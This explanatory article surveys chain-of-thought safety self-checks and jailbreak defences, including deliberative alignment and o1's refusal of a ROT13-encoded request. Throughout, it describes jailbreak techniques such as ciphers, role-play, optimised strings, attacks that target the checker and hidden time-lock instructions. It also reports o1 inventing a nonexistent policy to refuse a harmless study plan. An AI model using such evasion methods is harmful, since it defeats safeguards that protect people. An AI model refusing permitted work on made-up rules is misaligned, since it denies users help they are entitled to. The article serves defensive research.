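# Drafting an answer, checking its safety, then refusing or returning it: chain-of-thought self-checks in language models

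## How a model drafts, checks and refuses

A chain-of-thought self-check is a safety step that a language model performs in its own reasoning. The model drafts an answer, or a summary of one, in text that the user normally does not see. It then checks whether the draft breaks the safety policy, the written rules on what content the model may not provide, and returns either an answer or a refusal. Versions of the method differ mainly in when the check happens and which model performs it.

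The method addresses a weakness in refusal training, the older way of making models decline dangerous requests. Developers train a model to help with harmless requests and briefly refuse harmful ones. They use supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's own outputs and strengthen the behaviour that scores well. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) call the result brittle because the training emphasises when to refuse more than what makes an output unsafe. It therefore works on openly malicious requests but can fail when the wording conceals the purpose.

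Jailbreaks exploit that gap. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give help its developers trained it to refuse. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) group common jailbreaks by origin: fixed templates such as role-play or disguise, prompts that a second language model writes and refines, and strings that attackers optimise on an open model and then use on another.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes to reason before its final answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) represents the process as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C and produces intermediate thoughts T and an answer A. At first, users had to elicit the thoughts by giving worked examples or asking the model to think step by step. Developers then trained reasoning models, such as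 OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to produce them unprompted. Many providers hide T and show only A, so a model can write things in T that it should not show the user.

### The pipeline

In its simplest form the method has four steps:

1. The user sends a request x.
2. The model writes a draft d with x in view.
3. The model writes a check c with x, d and the safety policy in view, ending in a verdict of safe or unsafe.
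4. If the verdict is safe, the user receives d. Otherwise the user receives a refusal.

The model drafts an answer first because harm in a disguised request is easier to recognize in the reply than in the request. For example, a dangerous question set inside a short story may read as fiction, while the reply reads as instructions. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) base their Answer-Then-Check method on this observation in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*. Reasoning text also lets the model decode a request, follow its instructions and judge its safety in separate steps.

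Their notation differs from the four steps in two ways. First, the check depends only on the request and the draft. It doesn't need the policy text because fine-tuning has already taught the model the policy. Second, the model generates the final answer afresh from the request, the draft and the check. The verdict is therefore text that influences the final answer, and the model follows it only as reliably as it has been trained to, whereas a program that read the verdict and blocked the draft would enforce it every time.

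### Where the check can fall

A check that runs after the model finishes its answer has the most information, because it can read the whole text before release. Either the same model or a guard model (a separate model trained to classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe) can run the check. The drawbacks are that the user has to wait and a full answer may be wasted. Answer-Then-Check reduces both by drafting only a summary of a few sentences, checking it, and then writing the full answer.

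A check that runs while the model is writing its answer has only a partial draft to work with. It can stop a harmful reply after a few lines, but it may have to decide before the harmful part has appeared. *SoK* (2025), a survey, sorts jailbreak guardrails by whether they act before, during or after the model's processing. It reports that some of those that act during processing analyse the model's internal states or gradients rather than the text.

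A model can check whether a request is safe before drafting an answer. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for o1 and o3, the model reasons about how the policy applies to the request, then replies. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how models are trained to do this. A strong reasoning model receives a prompt along with the relevant policies and writes a chain of thought and a response, which become training examples for a weaker model. In OpenAI's version, as Yuan and colleagues explain, the training example keeps the original prompt but omits the policy text, so the trained model has to recall the policy from memory. The check takes little compute because the model can refuse without writing a draft, but the model has to find the intent in the request itself, where a jailbreak hides it.

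In the last position, the check happens only during training. A judge scores finished outputs against the policy, the score serves as a reward in reinforcement learning, and the released model runs without the judge. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with this kind of reward, but GPT-5 also learned to reason over the policy before replying, so real systems mix positions.

Engineers who defend whole products count more places than these four. Luo and Han list six: training the model, guarding the input, modifying the input, intervening during generation, refining the output and guarding the output. They tested 15 defences used at three of those places against 19 attacks and found that none was best everywhere. But they switched off reasoning in the target models, so their results provide little evidence about self-checks.

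### Two error rates

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer. Some papers report its complement, the defence success rate. The false refusal rate, which many authors call over-refusal, is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Evaluations of a defence have to report both attack success and false refusal, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

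Models that refuse more harmless prompts are not generally safer. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both figures below 1%. Adding a defence to a single model, however, can make it both safer and more likely to refuse harmless prompts. In comparisons by Cao and colleagues, a rival defence called STAIR-DPO raised the average defence success rate of Llama 3.1-8B from about 50% to 82%, but refusals on XSTest, a test set with harmless prompts that sound risky, rose from 6.4% to 36%.

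Attack success rates also call for some caution. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that their meaning varies across studies and even within them. A paper may average over all attempts, or count a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds, or if any of several attack variants does. The choice of judge matters just as much. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks that translate the request into a less common language. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant the absence of stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a language model looked for a specific and convincing harmful answer. For one target model, 31 of the 50 replies that a scoring model had selected merely translated the request back into English.

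### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model receives 1,000 disguised harmful requests and produces harmful drafts for 600 of them. A check that catches 90% of those drafts stops 540 and lets 60 through, so the attack success rate falls from 60% to 6%. If the check also wrongly flags 3% of harmless drafts, the model refuses 30 of every 1,000 harmless requests.

Whether six per cent against three is a good trade-off depends on how many requests are attacks. If one request in a thousand is a disguised attack, a million requests contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless requests. The check stops the same 540 harmful answers and refuses about 30,000 harmless requests, roughly 55 for every harmful answer it prevents. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the harmful answers are.

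Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p at 6% and 20 attempts, that is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. Nguyen and colleagues, who give the formula, also sent 50 plainly harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, without a jailbreak and at an ordinary sampling setting. Their stricter evaluator had found no harmful answers with one reply per request, but with 100 replies it found at least one for half of the requests. An informal reading by hand put that share at 42%.

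The 71% applies to a single request with a 6% chance of success on each attempt. It does not predict a benchmark average, because some requests are much easier to get past a model than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the failure rate on an individual request can fall exponentially with more attempts while the average across requests falls far more slowly. Suppose, as an extreme example, that 100 of the 1,000 requests succeed on 60% of attempts and the other 900 never succeed. The average success rate is 6% after one attempt and only about 10% after 20.

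### Why the two error rates do not simply multiply

The figure of 60 harmful answers is based on multiplying a 60% drafting failure rate by a 10% checking failure rate. This is sound if the check missed 10% of those same drafts, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the 10% was measured on other material, such as undisguised harmful text.

Multiplication is what makes layers of protection look so attractive. Two safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred would fail together one time in ten thousand, if their failures were independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this argument, known as defence in depth, and the independence on which it relies. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact expression for two layers that process the same input:

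P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. When ρ = 0, the formula reduces to multiplying the two rates. If the disguise in the invented example would defeat the check on 100 of the 1,000 requests, a modest correlation of 0.2 raises the number of harmful answers from 60 to about 89. If all 100 of those requests also produced harmful drafts, the number is 100. If the disguise makes the check less accurate, so that it misses 30% of the 600 harmful drafts, 180 would get through.

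Errors in drafting and self-checking are likely to be positively correlated, because the same network often does both and the deceptive prompt that shaped the draft is still in the context when the model writes the check. Removing the prompt would remove its influence on the check, but the model would then lack the parts of the request that determine whether a borderline draft is harmful.

Separate model judges can also miss the same dangerous actions. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, had judges review actions that software agents proposed, with no attacker adapting to them. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions would have missed 1.1% together if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%, or 29 of 560. A judge paired with fixed text-matching rules missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%. Using a different language model as the checker helps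 less than it would if models erred independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially between models that share a developer or base architecture and between more accurate models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a shared error that is internally consistent leaves no contradiction to detect, so a developer can't rely on disagreement to expose it.

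Part of this overlap arises because some harmful requests get past every safeguard more easily, rather than because the safeguards share machinery. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around the model Vicuna-7B, differences in how easily each harmful behaviour could be elicited accounted for 71% of the association between safeguards other than the guard model, compared with 34% on the more strictly trained Llama 2-7B. The source of the overlap makes little difference to whoever runs the system. Based on single-layer results, 47% of attacks should have got past the six layers other than the guard model, but 57% did. False refusals also accumulated. The full stack of seven refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% expected from adding up the layers' separate refusals.

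A model is also at a disadvantage when it judges its own text. In a comparison unrelated to safety, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had judges choose between answers written with and without user feedback. The small model Qwen3-8B, judging its own answers, was right 67.6% of the time, against 80.8% for a much stronger judge. At least part of that gap is due to Qwen3-8B being a weaker model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) kept the text the same and changed only where it appeared in the conversation. Across ten models, an action tended to be rated safer or more correct when it appeared as the model's own earlier output than when a user presented it, and the effect was strongest for text the model had just produced. In one test on computer code, ratings given in a fresh context ranked a working solution above a faulty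 one about 99% of the time, compared with 89% for ratings given in the same turn as the code. Telling the model that it was the author did not produce the effect, and a larger budget of hidden reasoning did not consistently reduce it.

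## LLM Self Defense: a second pass over the finished answer

The simplest check is to ask a language model whether a finished answer is harmful. Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, proposed this as a defence against jailbreaks. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner*, credit them as the first to check a model's answers for safety by prompting.

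LLM Self Defense inserts the finished answer into a fixed prompt for classifying whether the text contains harmful content. The prompt allows two outputs, "Yes, this is harmful" or "No, this is not harmful". A second instance of the same model, or a different model, receives this prompt without the user's request. If it outputs yes, the system withholds the answer. The method needs no training. It predates reasoning models, and the checker classifies the answer without first writing a chain of thought.

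Phute and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2-7B. They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model, using altered requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, to get the harmful ones. Each model was then asked whether its own answers and the other model's were harmful. Llama 2's judgments depended heavily on where this question appeared in the prompt.

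| Checker | Answers from | Accuracy, question before the text | Accuracy, question after the text | Harmless answers flagged, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 99% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 77% | 94.6% | 42% → 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 81.8% | 80% → 38% |

Llama 2 flagged even an answer about how to open a spreadsheet when the question about harm came before the answer. With the question placed after the answer, each model flagged 98% of its own harmful answers, and on that basis Phute and colleagues reported an attack success rate of "virtually 0".

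That figure comes from one missed answer in 50, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. The test was also easy. Phute and colleagues hand-picked explicit harmful answers from Llama 2, so few cases were borderline. They couldn't reproduce a well-known attack that uses optimised strings. No attacker in the test knew about the checker or tried to get past it.

### Later tests of the same check

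Larger tests found more errors. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024), in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, collected 484 harmful answers from Llama 2 and 552 harmless ones. When they set the yes-or-no check to catch 90% of the harmful answers, Llama 2 also flagged 24.8% of the harmless ones. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 caught only 69.2% when checking its own offensive text.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the problem was asking the model to judge whether text is harmful. Safety training teaches a model to refuse to write harmful text but gives it little practice at classifying text. So they asked the model to repeat its answer and treated a refusal as a sign that the answer was harmful. At the same 90% detection rate, Llama 2's false alarm rate fell to 2.0%. The method depends on the model having learned to refuse. With Mistral-7B, which had little safety training, the method flagged every harmless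 answer in four of five tests.

False alarms can make a model much less useful. *SafeDecoding* (2024) includes the method as a baseline on MT-Bench, which scores ordinary instruction-following out of 10. Llama 2 scored 1.31 with the check and 5.52 with a defence that paraphrases the user's prompt. Vicuna scored 6.48 with the check, so the damage depends heavily on the model doing the checking.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested a recent variant of the method against an attacker who tries again after failing. It added safety instructions to every prompt and then had the same model re-read its answer in a fresh context. On 300 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 18.3% with the added instructions alone, and the second reading reduced this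 to 9.7%. For Llama 3.1-8B, the rate fell from 6.0% to 4.0%. The check therefore stopped about half of the harmful answers that reached it on Qwen and a third on Llama, far below the 98% reported for LLM Self Defense.

Those figures are for one attempt per request. When a second language model could rewrite its attack up to ten times, it succeeded on 45.0% of requests against the defended Qwen and 11.7% against the defended Llama. The defence still helped, since the rates without any defence were 74.3% and 47.7%. Most of the rise on Qwen came from repeated attempts rather than from the attacker's use of the replies. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker that could read the replies succeeded on 48, and one that could not read them succeeded on 41.

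The whole defence also raised the false refusal rate on XSTest from 9.6% to 19.6% for Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% for Llama. The second reading caused only 16 of Qwen's 49 false refusals and 4 of Llama's 64. The added instructions accounted for most of the rest.

### Critique and revision

Anthropic used a similar second pass a year before LLM Self Defense, but to produce training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. They had the model write a critique identifying what was harmful in each reply, then rewrite the reply to remove the harmful content. Each round used one of 16 written principles, chosen at random.

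They ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, which produced about 731,000 revisions. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the prompts and revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers. The training examples left out the critiques, and the resulting model replied without first drafting and revising. After that, they trained the model further with reinforcement learning.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, even though the largest model often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques. When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, the smaller models did worse but the larger ones did about as well. A bad critique matters less in this process than in a filter like LLM Self Defense, because the model can still write a good revision after overstating the harm, while the filter would block a harmless answer.

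Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024), in *Break the Breakout*, moved critique and revision to the time when the user is waiting for an answer. A separate model, which they call a cost model, first rates how harmful the answer is. If the rating is too high, the answering model writes feedback on its answer and then revises it. The cycle repeats until the rating is low enough or the system reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

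The test used 619 jailbreak prompts, many of them several times, for 2,623 replies per model. One round cut the attack success rate from 74.1% to 2.0% for Starling-LM-7B and from 79.7% to 5.3% for Zephyr-7B. Neither model had much safety training. Three other defences that require no training still let through nearly half of the attacks or more. Further rounds helped, but the gains levelled off after about the fourth. After ten rounds, attacks still succeeded about 0.4% of the time against Starling and 1.4% against Zephyr.

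These rates are probably too low, because the cost model determined both when an answer needed rewriting and whether the attack had succeeded. If it misclassified a harmful answer as safe, the system released the answer and the experiment counted it as a successful defence. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) describes using human judges to avoid this problem, since an automatic grader that also served as the filter would appear perfect whatever its errors. Kim and colleagues' cost model was right on 95.6% of a standard test set, so its error rate could easily exceed the 2% attack success rate they report.

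The experiment also provides little evidence that a model can recognise harm in its own answers. Kim and colleagues noticed that their models could judge a harmful answer acceptable because it did what the user had asked, so they wrote the feedback prompt to state that the answer was harmful. The models did well at repairing an answer once they had been told it was harmful.

### Should the checker see the user's prompt?

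Kim and colleagues traced most of the failures to the rewriting step. The feedback was often correct, but the jailbreak was still in the model's context, and the model followed it again. Marking the request and the answer as data, so that they looked less like instructions, reduced attack success after one round to 0.5% for Starling and 1.8% for Zephyr.

LLM Self Defense avoids this danger by hiding the prompt, but this makes it harder to catch answers that are harmful only because of what the user wants them for. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the answers their method missed were of this kind, such as fake product reviews, which read like real ones and so can't be identified as harmful from the text alone. They also doubted whether these misses should count as errors, because the user could have obtained the same text by lying about its purpose.

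Hiding the prompt from the checker matters more when an attacker gets the model to disguise its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes answers in which innocent words stand for dangerous ones, so the text makes sense only alongside the request. The team at Anthropic replaced its separate trained classifiers for prompts and answers with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt.

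Testers then tried to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, which is less than half the rate per query. With so few cases, the difference could be luck. At the old rate, testers would expect to find about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and they would find two or fewer roughly one time in five. The new system also used a larger model to read the answers, so any improvement may not be due entirely to context.

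Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, compared the options more directly by giving a checking model the prompt alone, the answer alone, or both. All three arrangements worked against attack strings optimised only to fool the answering model. When Vicuna was both the answering model and the checker, attack success fell from 95% to 3% or less.

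The results changed when Brown and colleagues attacked the checker as well. With Vicuna as both the answering model and the checker, the most successful attack they tried against each arrangement succeeded 59% of the time when the checker saw only the prompt, 49% when it saw both texts and 67% when it saw only the answer. Hiding the prompt did not isolate the checker, because an attacker who influences the answer can reach the checker through it. With Llama 2 as the checker, the success rate was higher when it saw both texts (37%) than when it saw only the answer (21%), although the two figures involve different answering models. GPT-4 was a much stronger checker, and the attacks they tried on it when it saw both texts succeeded at most 10% of the time.

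These percentages are rough because Brown and colleagues used 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful whenever the released answer lacked a stock refusal phrase, which can inflate the rate. The arrangements also rank differently on Vicuna and Llama 2, so the experiment doesn't establish which is safest. It does show that a near-zero success rate for a fixed attack is weak evidence of safety against an attacker who targets the checker.

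Unlike LLM Self Defense, which checks the finished answer, Wu and colleagues' checker reads only the prompt. It runs while the main model is starting its answer, so an ordinary user barely waits. They reasoned that every jailbreak must contain the harmful request somewhere, and that a model asked to look for it can find it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did find it in their trial, which included only one example from each of three types of attack and one harmless prompt. They left resistance to attacks on the checker itself for future work.

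### A limit on checkers weaker than the model

Companies often want the checker to be cheaper than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this can make some harmful prompts impossible to detect. Their main theorem concerns filters that read prompts. Informally:

*Let G be any source of innocent prompts with enough variety. Then there exist an adversarial source G′, about as fast as G, and a language model M′ such that prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output, but no filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can tell prompts from G′ apart from prompts from G.*

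The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a way of sealing a message so that sealing it is quick but opening it takes a set amount of computation. The standard example uses the function

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n, where n = pq

and p and q are large secret primes. Without the primes, the only known way to compute f is to square r again and again, t times, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the last. Whoever chose the primes has a shortcut. They compute e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and then r^e mod n, which takes far fewer steps.

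Ball and colleagues choose t so that the model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter does not. G′ encrypts a harmful instruction with the puzzle's solution as the key and hides the result in the random choices used to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. M′ recovers those choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. The filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one within its time limit.

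The theorem shows that such a model exists, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may behave in a contrived way. They reply that artificial-looking weaknesses have turned into real ones before, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts. But a filter that fails on M′ can still work well on the models people use. Cunningham and colleagues guarded Claude Opus 4 with a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, and testers needed 100 hours to find the one attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

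This theorem does not apply when a model checks its own work, because the checker has as much computing power as the model it is checking. The check can still fail. For example, M′ has enough time to uncover the harmful instruction but follows it anyway.

Ball and colleagues prove a limit on output filters. For every model M, they construct a model M′ with a similar running time, along with a standard of harm under which the outputs of M′ are harmful. If time-lock puzzles exist, no efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from M's, even if it sees the prompt and runs for longer than the model. This includes a fresh instance of M′ that re-reads the finished answer, as in LLM Self Defense.

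That proof uses an unusual standard of harm, because judging whether an output is harmful means solving a puzzle that no efficient algorithm can solve. Such an output may resemble a complicated business plan whose damage nobody can foresee, but it is unlike weapon instructions, which are dangerous because people can read and follow them. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorems also don't establish how well a model would check a draft within the chain of thought that produced it, where it could read reasoning that an outside filter never receives.

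## An encoded request to OpenAI's o1: decoding, following instructions and judging safety

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) announced the training method behind its reasoning model o1. It includes a chain of thought in which o1 decodes a disguised request, compares it with the safety policy and refuses. The user writes the request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and surrounds it with instructions in ordinary English to fulfil the request in plain text without printing the decoded message.

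The hidden message asks for an untraceable way to handle payments for a pornography website, so that the police can't find the user. OpenAI shortened the chain of thought for publication. What remains runs in this order:

1. o1 sets out to decode the message silently, because the user has asked not to see it.
2. It converts the letters one by one and writes out the whole request in English.
3. It identifies the request as one for help with hiding from the police, which it considers disallowed or close to it.
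4. It turns to the policy. Running the site may be legal, but the wish to avoid the police suggests a crime, so o1 classes the request as seeking help with wrongdoing.
5. It returns to the user's instructions and works out that completing the request would mean giving the forbidden help. It concludes that the user encoded the message to get round the policy.
6. It refuses in a single sentence that explains none of this.

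The instruction not to print the decoded text applies to the answer. If a model without a private chain of thought followed it, the request would never appear in plain English. But o1 could follow the instruction and still have the English text in its chain of thought to work from.

### Decoding, obeying and judging in one pass

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. When it answers at once, the first few tokens mostly determine whether it refuses. Before then, it has to decode the message, work out what following the instructions would produce and judge the result against the policy, all without writing anything down. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) identify this lack of time to deliberate as one of two limits of ordinary safety training. The other is that models have to infer the rules from large sets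 of labelled examples because they are never shown the rules.

A model that starts helping before it works out what it is helping with is also unlikely to refuse later. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that once a model has begun to comply, its training on ordinary text makes it much more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly.

A chain of thought splits the work up. A model that answers at once draws its answer A from P(A | x), where x is the encoded prompt. In the example, o1 first writes a plain-English version u of the request, then a judgement v, then the answer, so the probability of the whole sequence is

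P(u | x) · P(v | x, u) · P(A | x, u, v)

The judgement now depends on u as well as x, and developers do most of their safety training on text like u.

### Two reasons why safety training fails

Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. The first, which they call competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can force a choice between avoiding harm and doing the other two. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can understand and act on inputs it never learned to refuse. OpenAI's example combines the two, because the cipher puts the request in an unfamiliar form and the instructions around it push the model to comply.

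To test the idea, Wei and colleagues tried 30 attack methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, and labelled each reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. Without any attack, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to one of the 32 requests.

Two attacks that relied on competing objectives got on-topic answers from GPT-4 to 22% and 25% of the requests. When Wei and colleagues changed only the wording that created the conflict, the rates fell to 6% and 0%. To test mismatched generalisation, they used Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of the requests when it also answered in Base64, but to only 9% when it answered in English. They infer that the opening words of a readable answer help to trigger a refusal. This gives some support to the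 idea behind o1's reasoning, because it suggests that a model judges a request better once the content is in plain text, though the difference is only 11 requests versus 3.

Attacks that combined several techniques succeeded far more often. The strongest got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests, and every request got an answer with at least one method.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect how the companies had trained these models, so they call their confirmation indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says the exact reasons for failure are poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for mismatched generalisation from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model can resist one at a time.

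Neither weakness should disappear as models get bigger. Competing objectives are built into the quantity that training maximises. For InstructGPT, the forerunner that Wei and colleagues use as their example, it has roughly this form:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E[log π(z)]

r scores a response y to a prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and z is ordinary pretraining text. The β term penalises the model for drifting from π₀'s behaviour, and the γ term rewards it for still predicting z well. Safety affects this objective only through r, so training trades it off against the other two terms at any model size.

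Mismatched generalisation can get worse as models get larger, because larger models can interpret more kinds of input. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to interpret the Base64 requests, while GPT-4 could.

### How writing the request out helps

Decoding first turns an unfamiliar input into a familiar one. Suppose a model can read m encodings and the policy covers n kinds of harm. In the worst case, a model that answers immediately needs safety training on all m × n combinations. A model that decodes first needs to learn the m encodings, which it mostly does in pretraining, and to judge the n kinds of harm in plain English. In practice, safety training carries over to some unfamiliar inputs, so decoding first saves less training than this, but developers no longer have to anticipate every encoding.

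Having o1 judge its own decoded text also gives the judge the same reading ability as the model that answers. Wei and colleagues argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A weaker filter that can't read Base64 can't flag a dangerous request written in it. Ball and colleagues' theorem about prompt filters depends on a similar gap between filter and model, which disappears when o1 does both jobs.

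Competing objectives are harder to deal with through a chain of thought. o1 states the conflict explicitly, writing that following the user's instructions would mean giving disallowed help, and then follows the policy. But a model could write the same sentence and follow the instructions anyway. Its choice depends on what training has rewarded, and it is still inclined to be helpful.

### Where the argument runs out

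A reasoning model could decode the same message and recommend a payment method without first judging whether the request is safe. OpenAI starts its safety training from a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, which can decode such messages but has no particular reason to refuse. A model may also write down that a request is dangerous and help anyway.

Better decoding also lets a model answer harmful requests that it once couldn't read. Given 32 such requests in Base64, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 1 on-topic answer, 2 refusals and 29 unclear replies, while GPT-4 gave 11 on-topic answers and 21 refusals. Although GPT-4 refused most of the requests, the share that got harmful answers rose from 3% to 34%.

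In 2023, GPT-4 could not yet read ROT13 reliably. It gave 5 on-topic answers, 7 refusals and 20 unclear replies to 32 requests written in the cipher, and Wei and colleagues predicted that a successor might read it reliably. If a successor understood all 32 requests and refused as often as GPT-4 did when its reply was clear (7 times in 12), it would answer about 13 of them, or 42%. If writing each request out in English made the successor refuse as often as GPT-4 refused undisguised requests, it would answer about one. Twelve clear replies are too few for a forecast, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on whether the model uses the decoded text.

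Decoding errors are probably less damaging than they might seem, because if o1 misreads the cipher and judges the wrong request, it is likely to answer the wrong request too.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's method for making the judgement happen is deliberative alignment. It has four stages.

**A helpful model.** OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data at all.

**Policy-aware examples.** Each training prompt x carries a label k for its safety category, such as self-harm or illicit behaviour. OpenAI puts the policy text for that category, sₖ, in the system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) and has the helpful model G write a chain of thought T and an answer A:

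(T, A) ~ G( · | sₖ, x)

When given the policy, the model tends to cite it and reason about it. A judge model that also has the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards those with low scores.

**Fine-tuning without the policy.** OpenAI then removes the policy from each example and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer from the prompt alone. In other words, it minimises

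−Σ log G(T, A | x)

This expression doesn't include the policy sₖ, so the model can only do well by storing the rules in its weights. The general technique is called context distillation.

**Reinforcement learning.** Finally, the model practises on safety prompts and the same judge, again with the policy to hand, scores its responses.

Unlike Constitutional AI, deliberative alignment keeps the reasoning about the rules in the training examples. OpenAI also contrasts it with Self-Refine, in which a model improves its answer by following a fixed series of prompts, without having learned any safety rules.

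*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* gives two reasons for taking the policy out of the prompt. A full policy makes every prompt long and slow to process, and the model may overlook the relevant part.

A model that relies on memory can also misremember. In its system card for o1 (a public report on a model's tests and risks), OpenAI (2024) describes a user who asked for a study plan to apply to a Chinese university. o1 reasoned that this might count as academic cheating, decided that it must not produce the text and refused, although no such policy existed. An automated monitor searched about 100,000 responses to synthetic prompts for deception and found 91 in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. That is about 0.09%, but the figure is rough because the monitor was only 92% accurate on a small validation set. The figure also covers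 all kinds of prompt, so the share could be higher among requests that touch on safety.

No human writes or labels any of the training answers. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage, since fewer people are qualified to grade answers as models improve, and they reserve human expertise for evaluation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, warns that a mistake in the starting model or the judge can become entrenched, because models write the examples, filter them and score the result. People check the outputs afterwards, but he expects them to catch roughly the problems that existing methods already catch. He considers the method a good way to teach a model a content policy but would be alarmed if a company relied on it as its main way of aligning more capable systems.

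Guan and colleagues tested each stage's contribution and found that fine-tuning on the policy-based reasoning gives the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning then refines the reasoning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also found benefits from reinforcement learning in open reasoning models. It compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on three published sets of safety reasoning, and with a method that trains on preferences between answers. Reinforcement learning produced the safest models and did more to preserve their general reasoning skills.

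### Test results from 2024 and 2025

OpenAI tested o1 on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that combines harmful requests with jailbreak techniques from the research literature. It reports a score called "goodness@0.1", which measures how safe the model's replies are against the most effective tenth of the techniques for each request. A score of 1 would mean that even the best attacks failed.

In its system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) compares o1 with two models that answer without a long chain of thought. Higher scores are better throughout.

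| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, goodness@0.1 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Jailbreaks by human testers | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Difficult disallowed requests | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
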